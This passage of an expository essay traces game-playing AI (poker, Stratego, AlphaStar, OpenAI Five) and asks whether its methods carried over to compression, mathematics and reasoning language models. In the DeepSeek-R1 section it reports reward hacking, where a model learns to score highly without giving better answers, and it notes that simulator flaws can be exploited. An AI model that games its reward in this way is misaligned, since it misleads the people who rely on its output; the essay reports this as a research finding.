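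Calculating regret also requires a payoff for every action the program didn't take. The rules of poker determine these payoffs, but in a salary negotiation nobody can look up how the employer would have answered a higher demand, and the employer's payoffs are unknown. A program could estimate those payoffs, but its strategy would then be an equilibrium of the estimated game and might work poorly in the real negotiation.

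Finally, poker has a fixed list of actions. A player can fold, call or raise, and Pluribus kept the raises manageable by considering at most 14 bet sizes at a time. That works because betting $201 is almost the same as betting $200. But a negotiator can offer shares instead of cash, bring in another bidder or leak the talks to a newspaper. Nobody can list all such moves in advance, and an important one may be left out. Much of what people call strategic ability is noticing such moves, which the poker matches didn't test.

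### Stratego and the same promises again

The poker methods had limits even in games that the theory covers, such as Stratego, which has two players, fixed rules, and a winner and a loser. The best poker programs kept track of every hand a player might hold, and Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, each side hides the identities of 40 pieces, which have more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for those methods. Sandholm's statement that his algorithms worked for any game with hidden information was therefore too strong in practice, even if it was correct in principle.

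DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash (2022), learned through self-play and did not look ahead during a game. The best human players were still better. It trained for two to three months on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips. The Ataraxos team estimated that such a run would cost $3 million to $4.5 million, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Ataraxos needed 16 graphics processors for a week and another four for four days. It played 163 million games against itself, and DeepNash played about 34 times as many.

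One reason for the difference is how Ataraxos learned. Self-play with hidden information tends to cycle between strategies, as when a program that plays too much rock switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again. Sokota and colleagues counteracted this by penalising the program for straying too far from random play. Early in training they combined a strong penalty with large changes in strategy, and later they reduced both. A separate network predicted the hidden pieces, so the program could look ahead from a sample of likely arrangements without listing them all.

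Hidden information alone no longer keeps programs from beating top human players. The program that beat Niemeijer also played 40 games against visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship and lost two. A version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three players who had each been world champion twice. The Generals.io program that Straka and colleagues trained came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

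After Libratus won at poker in 2017, Carnegie Mellon listed military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity among its possible uses. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT article about Ataraxos, mentions the same three uses, but says only that the system could help with them "someday". More than nine years after Libratus's win, the article gives no example of the poker methods doing any of these jobs.

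Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that have a fast, accurate simulator, so it is narrower than the claim Brown and Sandholm made for Libratus. It is also better, because someone can check whether a problem has such a simulator before spending money on it.

Cybersecurity comes closest to having an accurate simulator, since a defender can copy a computer network and let programs attack the copy, although real attackers may find actions that the copy leaves out. Negotiation is much harder to simulate, because a simulator would have to predict how particular people respond to offers. Military planners can simulate battles quickly, but they have few real battles to check the results against. A program that practised 163 million times in an inaccurate simulator could become very good at exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

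## Did winning at StarCraft and Dota lead to planning outside games?

Poker and Stratego players take turns, which gives them time to think. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, everyone acts at once in real time, which is one reason researchers saw them as a step towards the real world. A StarCraft player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's base. In Dota, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other team's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero.

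Both games hide the parts of the map where a player has no units or buildings, and results take a long time to arrive. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that introduced its StarCraft program, says that a game can last an hour and that an early decision may not bring a benefit until much later. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave similar reasons for OpenAI's work on Dota. The table uses the two companies' figures.

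| Game | Decisions in a game | Options at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 80 | About 35 |
| Go | About 150 | About 250 |
| Dota 2 | About 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| StarCraft II | Thousands | About 10²⁶ |

These numbers make the video games look harder than they are. OpenAI's Dota program made more than seven decisions a second, so most decisions only continued what it was already doing. In StarCraft, sending a soldier to one spot and sending it to the spot beside it count as two different options.

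### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how its neural network learned to predict what players did in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made the program better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then had it play other programs and adjusted it to favour actions that led to wins. Throughout this stage, DeepMind penalised the network for straying from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game.

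AlphaStar learned much of its long-range strategy from the human games, because a program that experiments at random almost never finds a good long plan. A program that already fights well with ground units will lose more often when it first builds aircraft, so it will stop building them before it learns to use them. In a smaller experiment, a version with no human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. The version with all the human data reached 1,540.

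Programs trained by self-play can cycle between strategies in StarCraft, as they do in Stratego. To prevent this, DeepMind trained twelve programs in a league that also kept frozen copies of their earlier versions. Three main agents, one for each StarCraft race (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), trained to beat every other program in the league. Three "main exploiters" played only against the main agents, to expose their flaws. Six "league exploiters" trained to find strategies that no program in the league could beat. An exploiter only had to expose a weakness, so it could be a poor player in general, like the program that later beat KataGo at Go.

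A main agent played about half its games against past members of the league, and met the hardest ones most often:

weight of an opponent = (1 − chance of beating it)^p

Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The opponents' weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. In the smaller experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The full league trained for 44 days, and The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) put the cost at more than $3 million.

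### AlphaStar against people

In December 2018 an early AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. It could play only Protoss against Protoss, so TLO, who specialises in Zerg, had to play Protoss. Synced (2019) reported that he rated his own Protoss play "not pro level". A week later AlphaStar also won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players. When DeepMind announced the results in January, MaNa played a new version live and won.

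That version had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought these handicaps were the main reasons it lost, but he couldn't rule out that MaNa had found a flaw the earlier versions shared. The two professionals faced a different agent in each of the eleven games, so they had little chance to learn any one opponent's habits. The 10–0 record is therefore weak evidence that AlphaStar had no obvious weaknesses.

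From July 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in online games in Europe under anonymous accounts. This version played all three races, used a camera view, and had tighter limits on how fast it could act. The final version won 61 of 90 games against high-ranked players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Its ratings placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. That left about 180 players it did not outrank, and the ranking covered only the European server, although every world champion before 2018 had been Korean.

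TLO's rating on the same system was about 6,336. Vinyals and colleagues give a formula that turns a gap in ratings into a chance of winning:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) ÷ 568)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from the mean. Applying the formula to AlphaStar and TLO gives these figures:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Chance of beating TLO |
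|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

Each rating comes from only 30 games and could easily be off by 100 points, so AlphaStar's Protoss version may have been as good as TLO, a strong professional but not the world's best player. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who has run StarCraft tournaments for programs, told Smithsonian Magazine that AlphaStar had beaten "sort of low-tier" professionals. He added that it had to be retrained for each new map, while people adapt much faster.

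AlphaStar was therefore not superhuman in the strict sense of reliably beating the best players. Korzekwa (2020) dated superhuman StarCraft play to 2018, which is too early by that standard. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymous games also could not show how AlphaStar would do against someone who had studied it.

AlphaStar's best result may have come in November 2019 at BlizzCon, the game publisher's convention, where it played Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, but the evidence is poor. In a forum discussion of a post by youngjiddle (2019), one fan reported that AlphaStar won 4–1. Another replied that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts, and a third disputed which races Serral and AlphaStar had played. In a second thread, *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), somebody recalled Serral beating AlphaStar's Terran version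 in another game.

If the 4–1 score is right, AlphaStar could at least compete with the best players. But five games on unfamiliar equipment can't show that it was better than Serral. The Korean player Dark, not Serral, won the world title at the same event, according to Upcomer's *Dark wins the StarCraft II WCS Global Finals at BlizzCon 2019*.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's Dota program, OpenAI Five, learned without studying human games. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. The network trained against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. Training lasted ten months. At its peak, OpenAI used 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network, in batches of nearly three million moments of play. More than twenty times, after the network's design or Dota itself changed, engineers transferred what the old network had learned into a new one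 instead of starting again.

According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, an earlier version of OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018 in a cut-down form of Dota. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. AlphaStar never had a comparable win, but two games is a very small sample, and these were also played in a cut-down form of Dota.

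Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Choosing heroes who work well together is a large part of Dota strategy, and 17 heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with about 168 million for 117. OpenAI also removed some items that let a player control several units at once. People wrote fixed scripts for the order in which the program's heroes bought items and gained abilities.

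Berner and colleagues recognised that one match couldn't show how the program would cope with unusual opponents, so they let the public play it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Those teams may have found a weakness or just been very good, and the totals don't show which. OpenAI's test was still better than DeepMind's in one respect, because people knew what they were playing and could try again.

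### Fast hands or good strategy?

StarCraft rewards fast, accurate clicking. A player with the smaller army can win a battle by controlling each soldier better, and simple programs had done this for years but could not beat a strong human. Critics of the 10–0 result suspected that AlphaStar had won through this kind of clicking.

DeepMind replied that, on average, AlphaStar took about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and needed about a third of a second to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions rather than by clicking faster.

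Korzekwa found that the players' peak speeds in the second game against MaNa, which seemed to support DeepMind, came from different kinds of actions. In their fastest five seconds, MaNa acted at a rate of 615 actions a minute and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and a building, without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when almost every action mattered.

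Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Their peak speeds in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had probably decided the match, though he warned that he was not a StarCraft expert and had judged by eye which actions belonged to combat. His evidence is much better than DeepMind's, because an average doesn't show the bursts of speed that critics complained about.

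DeepMind limited how many actions the early AlphaStar could take a minute, and the program saved its actions for the moments when they were most useful. Some critics overstated the problem. For example, *Take that humans*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, described the program as able to take any number of actions a minute.

The early AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person sees one screen at a time and has to spend time looking around. DeepMind argued that this didn't matter much, because a version limited to a camera view was almost as strong in the company's internal rankings. Vinyals and colleagues later found that the camera view did reduce performance.

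DeepMind's follow-up post in October, *AlphaStar* (2019), gives the new speed limit as 22 actions in any five seconds. Korzekwa studied recordings of games that players believed were against this version and found peaks of no more than 380 actions a minute, all outside combat. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits and co-authored the paper, thought AlphaStar's control was excellent but possible for a human. AlphaStar still reached the top league, so it didn't need superhuman speed to beat most good players, though it probably did to beat MaNa 5–0.

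The evidence about AlphaStar's strategy is mixed. Professionals said it had shown them ideas they hadn't considered, and TLO admired its judgement of when to fight and when to retreat. But Korzekwa describes games in which it apparently trapped itself behind its own buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or kept using a plan that wasn't working. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, a leading British player, found its execution very good but its strategic choices often inefficient, according to Film Stories' *AlphaStar AI scores Grandmaster rank in StarCraft 2*.

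Fast control can even make it harder to learn strategy. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit on how fast AlphaStar could act during training, it became weaker. They suggest that it perfected small fights instead of trying different strategies.

Speed was less of an issue in Dota, where each player mostly controls one hero. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250. It also received all the available information at once, as numbers, while people have to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues didn't think these differences had much effect on the comparison with humans.

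### Did the programs plan ahead?

Both programs did things that paid off many minutes later. OpenAI measured how far ahead its training looked with a quantity called the horizon:

horizon = time between decisions ÷ (1 − γ)

Training multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ for each step before the reward arrives. With decisions 0.133 seconds apart and γ at 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes, which means a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. When OpenAI lengthened a trained program's horizon to between six and twelve minutes, the program won more often. This is good evidence that the program could learn which actions help in the long run.

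Winning at StarCraft and Dota is much weaker evidence of planning. Neither program used tree search during a game. Each network took in what had happened so far and produced the next action. A network trained on thousands of years of play can learn that gathering resources early tends to win, and then gather resources early without predicting what will follow. It might instead have learned to predict consequences internally. We would expect wins in either case, so they are little help in deciding which explanation is right.

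The developers also made it easier for the systems to learn despite delayed results. OpenAI Five received rewards during the game for actions such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues found these rewards important for training. AlphaStar learned its openings from human games. Delayed results were one of the main reasons for calling these games realistic, so wins achieved with this help are weaker evidence about planning.

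Korzekwa thought AlphaStar showed either that AI could plan for the long term and balance competing priorities, or that high-level StarCraft did not require these abilities, even though it seemed to. AlphaStar's habit of sticking with failing plans favours the second explanation, at least for the level it reached. In an online session with Oriol Vinyals and David Silver, who led the AlphaStar team, a questioner similarly complained that OpenAI Five played badly in slow games and whenever it was behind. That was before the match with OG, and Berner and colleagues report that later versions learned to avoid fights and gather resources when losing.

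### What the developers hoped for, and what followed

In January 2019 DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's methods might help with weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding, because all involve predictions over long sequences. By October Vinyals and colleagues had also mentioned personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI made a narrower claim. They expected their methods to solve any zero-sum contest between two teams that could be simulated hundreds of thousands of times at once, which describes few problems outside games.

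Both companies soon moved on. OpenAI ended its main Dota training run on 22 April 2019, the day after the public games finished. DeepMind declared its StarCraft challenge complete that October, and Silver said the team might rest there. There seems to be no public example of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five doing a job outside its game, which is unsurprising because each network could only take in descriptions of one game and produce commands for it. The hopes were mostly about reusing the methods, so the programs' retirement is only weak evidence against those hopes.

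StarCraft resembles war, so people also asked whether AlphaStar had military uses. Silver said in Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) that DeepMind had a policy of never helping to develop military applications, and that the game was too different from real combat for AlphaStar to have a direct one. Elsewhere he compared the idea to finding a military use for a chess program. He had an interest in downplaying AlphaStar's military potential, but no public evidence has emerged that any army used it.

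An earlier game win also gave reason for caution. According to The Conversation's *Robots can outwit us on the virtual battlefield*, a program called Eurisko won the 1981 US championship of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of 100 ships. The organisers changed the rules to stop computers from winning, but Eurisko won again the next year. Its inventor retired it after the organisers threatened to abolish the tournament. Eurisko was made an honorary admiral in the game but never had a real naval role.

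### Why was there no later champion match?

Neither company arranged a longer match against the world's best players under full, agreed rules. They may have expected to lose, or they may not have cared enough to continue.

For Dota, lack of interest is the better explanation. After beating the champions, OG, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth as much computing. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the version that beat OG, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. OpenAI could almost certainly have beaten OG again under the same rules. Adding the other 100 heroes would have been harder, but nobody knows how much harder because OpenAI never finished adding them.

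Difficulty probably played a larger part for StarCraft. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's ratings were no better than TLO's, and a champion with time to study it would have looked for the kind of flaw that MaNa exploited. But AlphaStar had risen from the top 0.5% of players to the top 0.15% in the last 17 of those days, so more training might have closed much of the gap. DeepMind had already announced success and had little to gain from paying for more training and risking a public defeat.

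## Which methods from game systems carried over to general AI?

DeepMind has used AlphaZero's method, or MuZero's version of it, to compress video, find algorithms for multiplying matrices and sorting numbers, and prove theorems. Each time, researchers first had to describe the problem as a single-player game. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were never used outside their games.

| System | A move | What earns a good score | Main result |
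|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero-RC | Choose how coarsely to store a video frame | Better pictures within a size limit | Up to 6.3% fewer bits for the same measured quality |
| AlphaTensor | Subtract a simple piece from a block of numbers | Reaching zero in few moves | Some matrix multiplications in fewer steps than any known method |
| AlphaDev | Add one instruction to a program | Correct output, produced quickly | Sorting up to 70% faster for five items |
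| AlphaProof | Take one step in a proof | A complete proof in few steps | Three of the six problems at a mathematics olympiad |

### AlphaZero's method outside games

The video compressor VP9 gives each frame a number from 0 to 255, which sets how much detail to discard. If it uses too many bits on a quiet opening, it has too few left for the action later, so choosing these numbers well takes planning. Compression has no opponent, so Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, made MuZero compete against its own past results. It received a reward of 1 for beating its past average on the same video and size limit, and −1 for doing worse.

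On 3,062 short clips, the better of two versions of the program needed 6.28% fewer bits than VP9's usual method to reach the same quality by a pixel-by-pixel measure. The program had trained to improve that measure. The saving was only 1.88% by VMAF, which is meant to reflect how good a video looks to people.

AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) represents the task as a game played on a three-dimensional block of numbers. Each move subtracts a simpler block that stands for one multiplication, and the player wins when only zeros remain.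 A won game therefore always gives a correct method, with one multiplication per move.

AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed for two 4×4 matrices to 47, but only in arithmetic that tracks just whether numbers are odd or even. In ordinary arithmetic it improved on other sizes, such as cutting 4×5 by 5×5 from 80 multiplications to 76. Plain AlphaZero would have done substantially worse. Fawzi and colleagues designed a new network for the blocks of numbers that represent these problems, and gave it practice puzzles built backwards from known answers.

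AlphaDev writes short programs in a processor's basic instructions. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, report that its programs sort three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18, and five in 42 instead of 46. One saving came from finding the smaller of two numbers instead of the smallest of three, because an earlier step had ensured that the third was no smaller than the second. A widely used C++ library adopted the resulting routines, which are up to 70% faster for lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

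Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether they needed AlphaZero's method. They gave at least as much computing to an older method, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. It did worse than AlphaDev when both started from nothing. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on lists of a fixed length and used less computing, but AlphaDev still did better on programs that had to handle lists of several lengths. AlphaZero's method therefore helped on the harder problems, but on the simplest ones the older method did as well when given a good starting point.

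*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, the most ambitious of the four systems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It treats proving as a game in which the position is whatever remains to be proved and each step loses a point. A network generates candidate steps and estimates how many more the proof will need, and tree search explores the promising steps.

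Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a program that learns mathematics needs many different problems. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof also had help and much more time than the contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, a language model suggested possible answers to prove, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each solution.

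These results are better evidence for DeepMind's 2016 claim that its learning methods were general purpose than success at another board game would have been. But people still had to do a lot of work to apply the methods, inventing a game and adapting the method each time. All four systems are also still specialists that can't do each other's tasks, such as proving theorems or compressing video.

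AlphaProof also departed from AlphaGo Zero by learning from human examples. Before it attempted any proofs of its own, its network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical writing, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

### The route through text

General-purpose language models learn most of what they know by predicting text. Given the start of a passage, a model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. To predict well across a large share of human writing, the model has to pick up grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming, so one network gains many abilities that nobody trained separately.

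Game milestones gave little warning of progress in language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, in February 2019, a few weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over professionals and two months before OpenAI Five beat OG. A list of AI wins over human players would have included both game programs but left out GPT-2, because it didn't compete against anyone.

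Language models improved by learning from more human writing, whereas progress in games had suggested that AI should rely less on human knowledge. From AlphaGo to MuZero, DeepMind kept removing human knowledge, and its programs became stronger or more general. Its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, was very weak without human games, which hinted that human data still mattered, but it was easy to see this weakness as temporary.

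Plaat's textbook, whose preface dates from April 2020, presents game research as progress from narrow AI towards "somewhat more general intelligence". The book's four main technologies are planning, sampling, deep reinforcement learning and self-play. In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which could do many tasks without having been trained by any of these methods.

### Rewarding answers that a computer can check

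Researchers returned to some methods from game systems once language models were good enough to build on. The main one was reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat choices that lead to a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model this way.

DeepSeek began with a large model that had learned to predict text. It gave the model problems with known answers and had it write 16 solutions to each. A simple program checked the final answers, and DeepSeek then calculated how much better or worse each solution was than the rest of its group:

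advantage = (solution's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring a separate reward for using the correct format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right solutions more likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

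DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. At this stage, DeepSeek hadn't shown it any worked solutions to imitate. Its answers grew longer during training as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

As in AlphaZero, the reward depended on the final result, and DeepSeek's model could find its own way of getting there. But the model had no opponent, and it had to be much more capable at the start. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because one of two random players still wins, which gave it something to learn from. A model that writes random text would almost never solve a competition problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. DeepSeek tried the same training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and got no meaningful improvement.

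The method also depends on a checker that the model can't fool. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used another neural network to predict which answers people would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that too much training on these predictions led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. DeepSeek therefore used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training.

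### Thinking for longer

Noam Brown, who built the poker program Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model reasons at length before it answers. Brown argued from his work on poker that researchers had put too much effort into larger models and too little into giving programs time to think.

Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe how search during play improved poker programs. Teams in the annual computer poker competition had competed mainly by building bigger models. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico lost to four professionals by 91 big blinds per 1,000 hands. Two years later Libratus, which refined its strategy during each hand, won comfortably. Libratus was also repaired each night, however, so its win doesn't isolate the effect of search. AlphaGo Zero is a better test, because it was superhuman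 at Go with tree search but not without it.

Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes on an interview with Brown, equates a unit of extra computing when answering with making the model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. No single figure can be right for every task, since more time helps a model solve a puzzle but not recall a date it never learned. According to the notes, reasoning of this kind became possible only after GPT-4, which fits DeepSeek's failure with smaller models. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown argues that a single benchmark score is now misleading because performance depends so much on how much computing a model uses to answer.

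Models can think for longer without tree search. AlphaGo and AlphaZero inspired DeepSeek to try Monte Carlo tree search. It split solutions into steps so that a program could explore different continuations. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network to evaluate unfinished solutions, as AlphaGo's value network evaluated positions, and DeepSeek found it very hard to train one well enough for the model to keep improving.

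DeepSeek found that tree search could improve a language model's answers when a trained value network was already available, but it did not find that a model could keep improving by learning from its own searches. It did not rule out tree search for language models, and others have tried again. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search in training on problems with checkable answers.

### Influence or resemblance?

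Some of the influence of game research is well documented. Several of AlphaProof's developers had worked on AlphaZero, and they adapted its algorithm directly. Brown argued for more thinking time based on his work in poker, and he brought that argument to OpenAI. DeepSeek cited AlphaGo as the inspiration for a method that it later abandoned.

Other connections are weaker than they sound. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces o1 as the most general combination so far of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". That is an interviewer's description, and OpenAI published few details about o1's training. A reasoning model can drop one approach and try another while writing a single continuous text, which resembles tree search but doesn't require a program that keeps track of the branches. Rewarding a program's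 successful outputs is also much older than AlphaGo, since the REINFORCE algorithm, which does this, dates from 1992.

Reasoning models drew some of their methods from game systems, which had demonstrated that those methods could work. The evidence doesn't show that researchers would have missed these ideas without AlphaGo.

### Training language models on games

A more direct way to look for transfer is to train a language model on games and test it on something else. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not part of the training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

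| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Whether reasoning improved depended on the opponent used in training. Models trained against an opponent that moved at random got worse at reasoning. One that trained against a fixed commercial model raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had found weaknesses in that opponent to exploit. Self-play avoided this because the opponent improved at the same rate as the model.

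Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits that also help with mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time. They used another language model to look for these habits in the games and the mathematical solutions. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions late in training. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

More likely, the games mostly brought out abilities the models already had. The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Three-card poker alone accounted for 9.4 of the 10.5 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained, and it is hard to see how such a small game could teach that much mathematics.

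The game results support the same conclusion. Before self-play training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe, so it was probably failing to use what it knew. The ordinary instruction-following version of the model averaged 57.6% against a commercial opponent across six games, close to the 59.5% the base model reached after self-play.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on games. One was a version of Snake in which two snakes compete for apples. The model saw a position and had to name the best and worst next moves. In another game, it had to work out how far an object had been turned. The researchers then tested the model on visual mathematics, arithmetic about pictures of coloured blocks, and geometry. They also ran several controls with Snake alone.

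| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Block pictures | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Rewards for correct moves | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| The same, without hints on how to reason | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Rewards for matching random moves | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Imitation of correct moves | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

The random moves are a useful control because earlier researchers had found that some language models got better at mathematics even with random rewards, which suggested that almost any training of this kind would help. With random moves, most of the gain disappeared, so the model needed correct information about which moves were good. The hints were a possible flaw in the design, because some were mathematical, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. They account for only a small part of the improvement on block pictures, but about half of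 the improvement in geometry and most of the small improvement in mathematics.

Xie and colleagues also claim that training on games led to geometry scores 28.7 points higher than training on mathematics did. That margin comes from a single test, on which a model trained on mathematics scored 3.8%. The original model scored 45.6% on the same test, so the mathematics-trained model was probably giving answers in a form the grader didn't accept. On the other geometry test, the mathematics-trained model scored 53.1% and the game-trained model 51.0%.

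Sala and Gobet's objection to the studies of chess lessons also applies here, because a model trained on Snake should be compared with one given the same amount of training on something else. Six other models, built from the same base model and trained on ordinary reasoning problems, scored between 65% and 83% on the block pictures, though some had been trained on similar questions. Most of the largest gain from Snake therefore doesn't seem to be specific to games.

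Training on one game can also help a model play another. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that trained on Minesweeper and then, with its network's weights fixed, got steadily better at Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Training on Frozen Lake likewise helped with Minesweeper. Both games involve avoiding hidden or marked dangers on a small grid, so this is weaker evidence of general transfer than the tests on mathematics.

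The best next test would be an independent replication on much stronger models. SPIRAL's results suggest the gains would be small, because such models have already had a lot of reasoning training.

### A cheap and reliable test of success

Where game methods worked well, a computer could check quickly and reliably whether an attempt had succeeded. AlphaTensor succeeded if its block of numbers reached zero, and AlphaProof succeeded if Lean accepted its proof. The experiment with random moves in Snake shows what happens when the test is unreliable.

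The test has to be quick and inexpensive because the program needs it so often. DeepSeek's model wrote about 5.3 million solutions during its first round of reinforcement learning. Paying experts to grade that many would have been impractical, and even an expert might have to wait years to find out whether a business plan or a peace proposal worked.

Mathematics meets this condition unusually well, since a theorem can be extremely hard to prove and still have a proof that a computer can check in minutes. This helps explain why AI succeeded at mathematics so much sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected. They may have judged tasks by how hard people find them.

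In November 2025, Hubert and colleagues still expected research mathematics to be a considerable further step, because it requires new concepts as well as solutions to set problems. Less than a year later, OpenAI posted hundreds of new mathematical results. This is what one would expect if AI progress depends more on how easily answers can be checked than on how hard the problems are for people. It doesn't prove that training on checkable answers was responsible, since models also grew and used more computing power over the same period.

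Besides a good test of success, methods from game systems need a program that succeeds often enough to learn from the test. Computers could already check proofs in 2016, and mathematicians had used them to verify the four-colour theorem, but no program could find difficult proofs often enough to learn much from having them checked. Language models later could, because they first learned from human mathematics.

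## Do game scores track the other abilities of general-purpose models?

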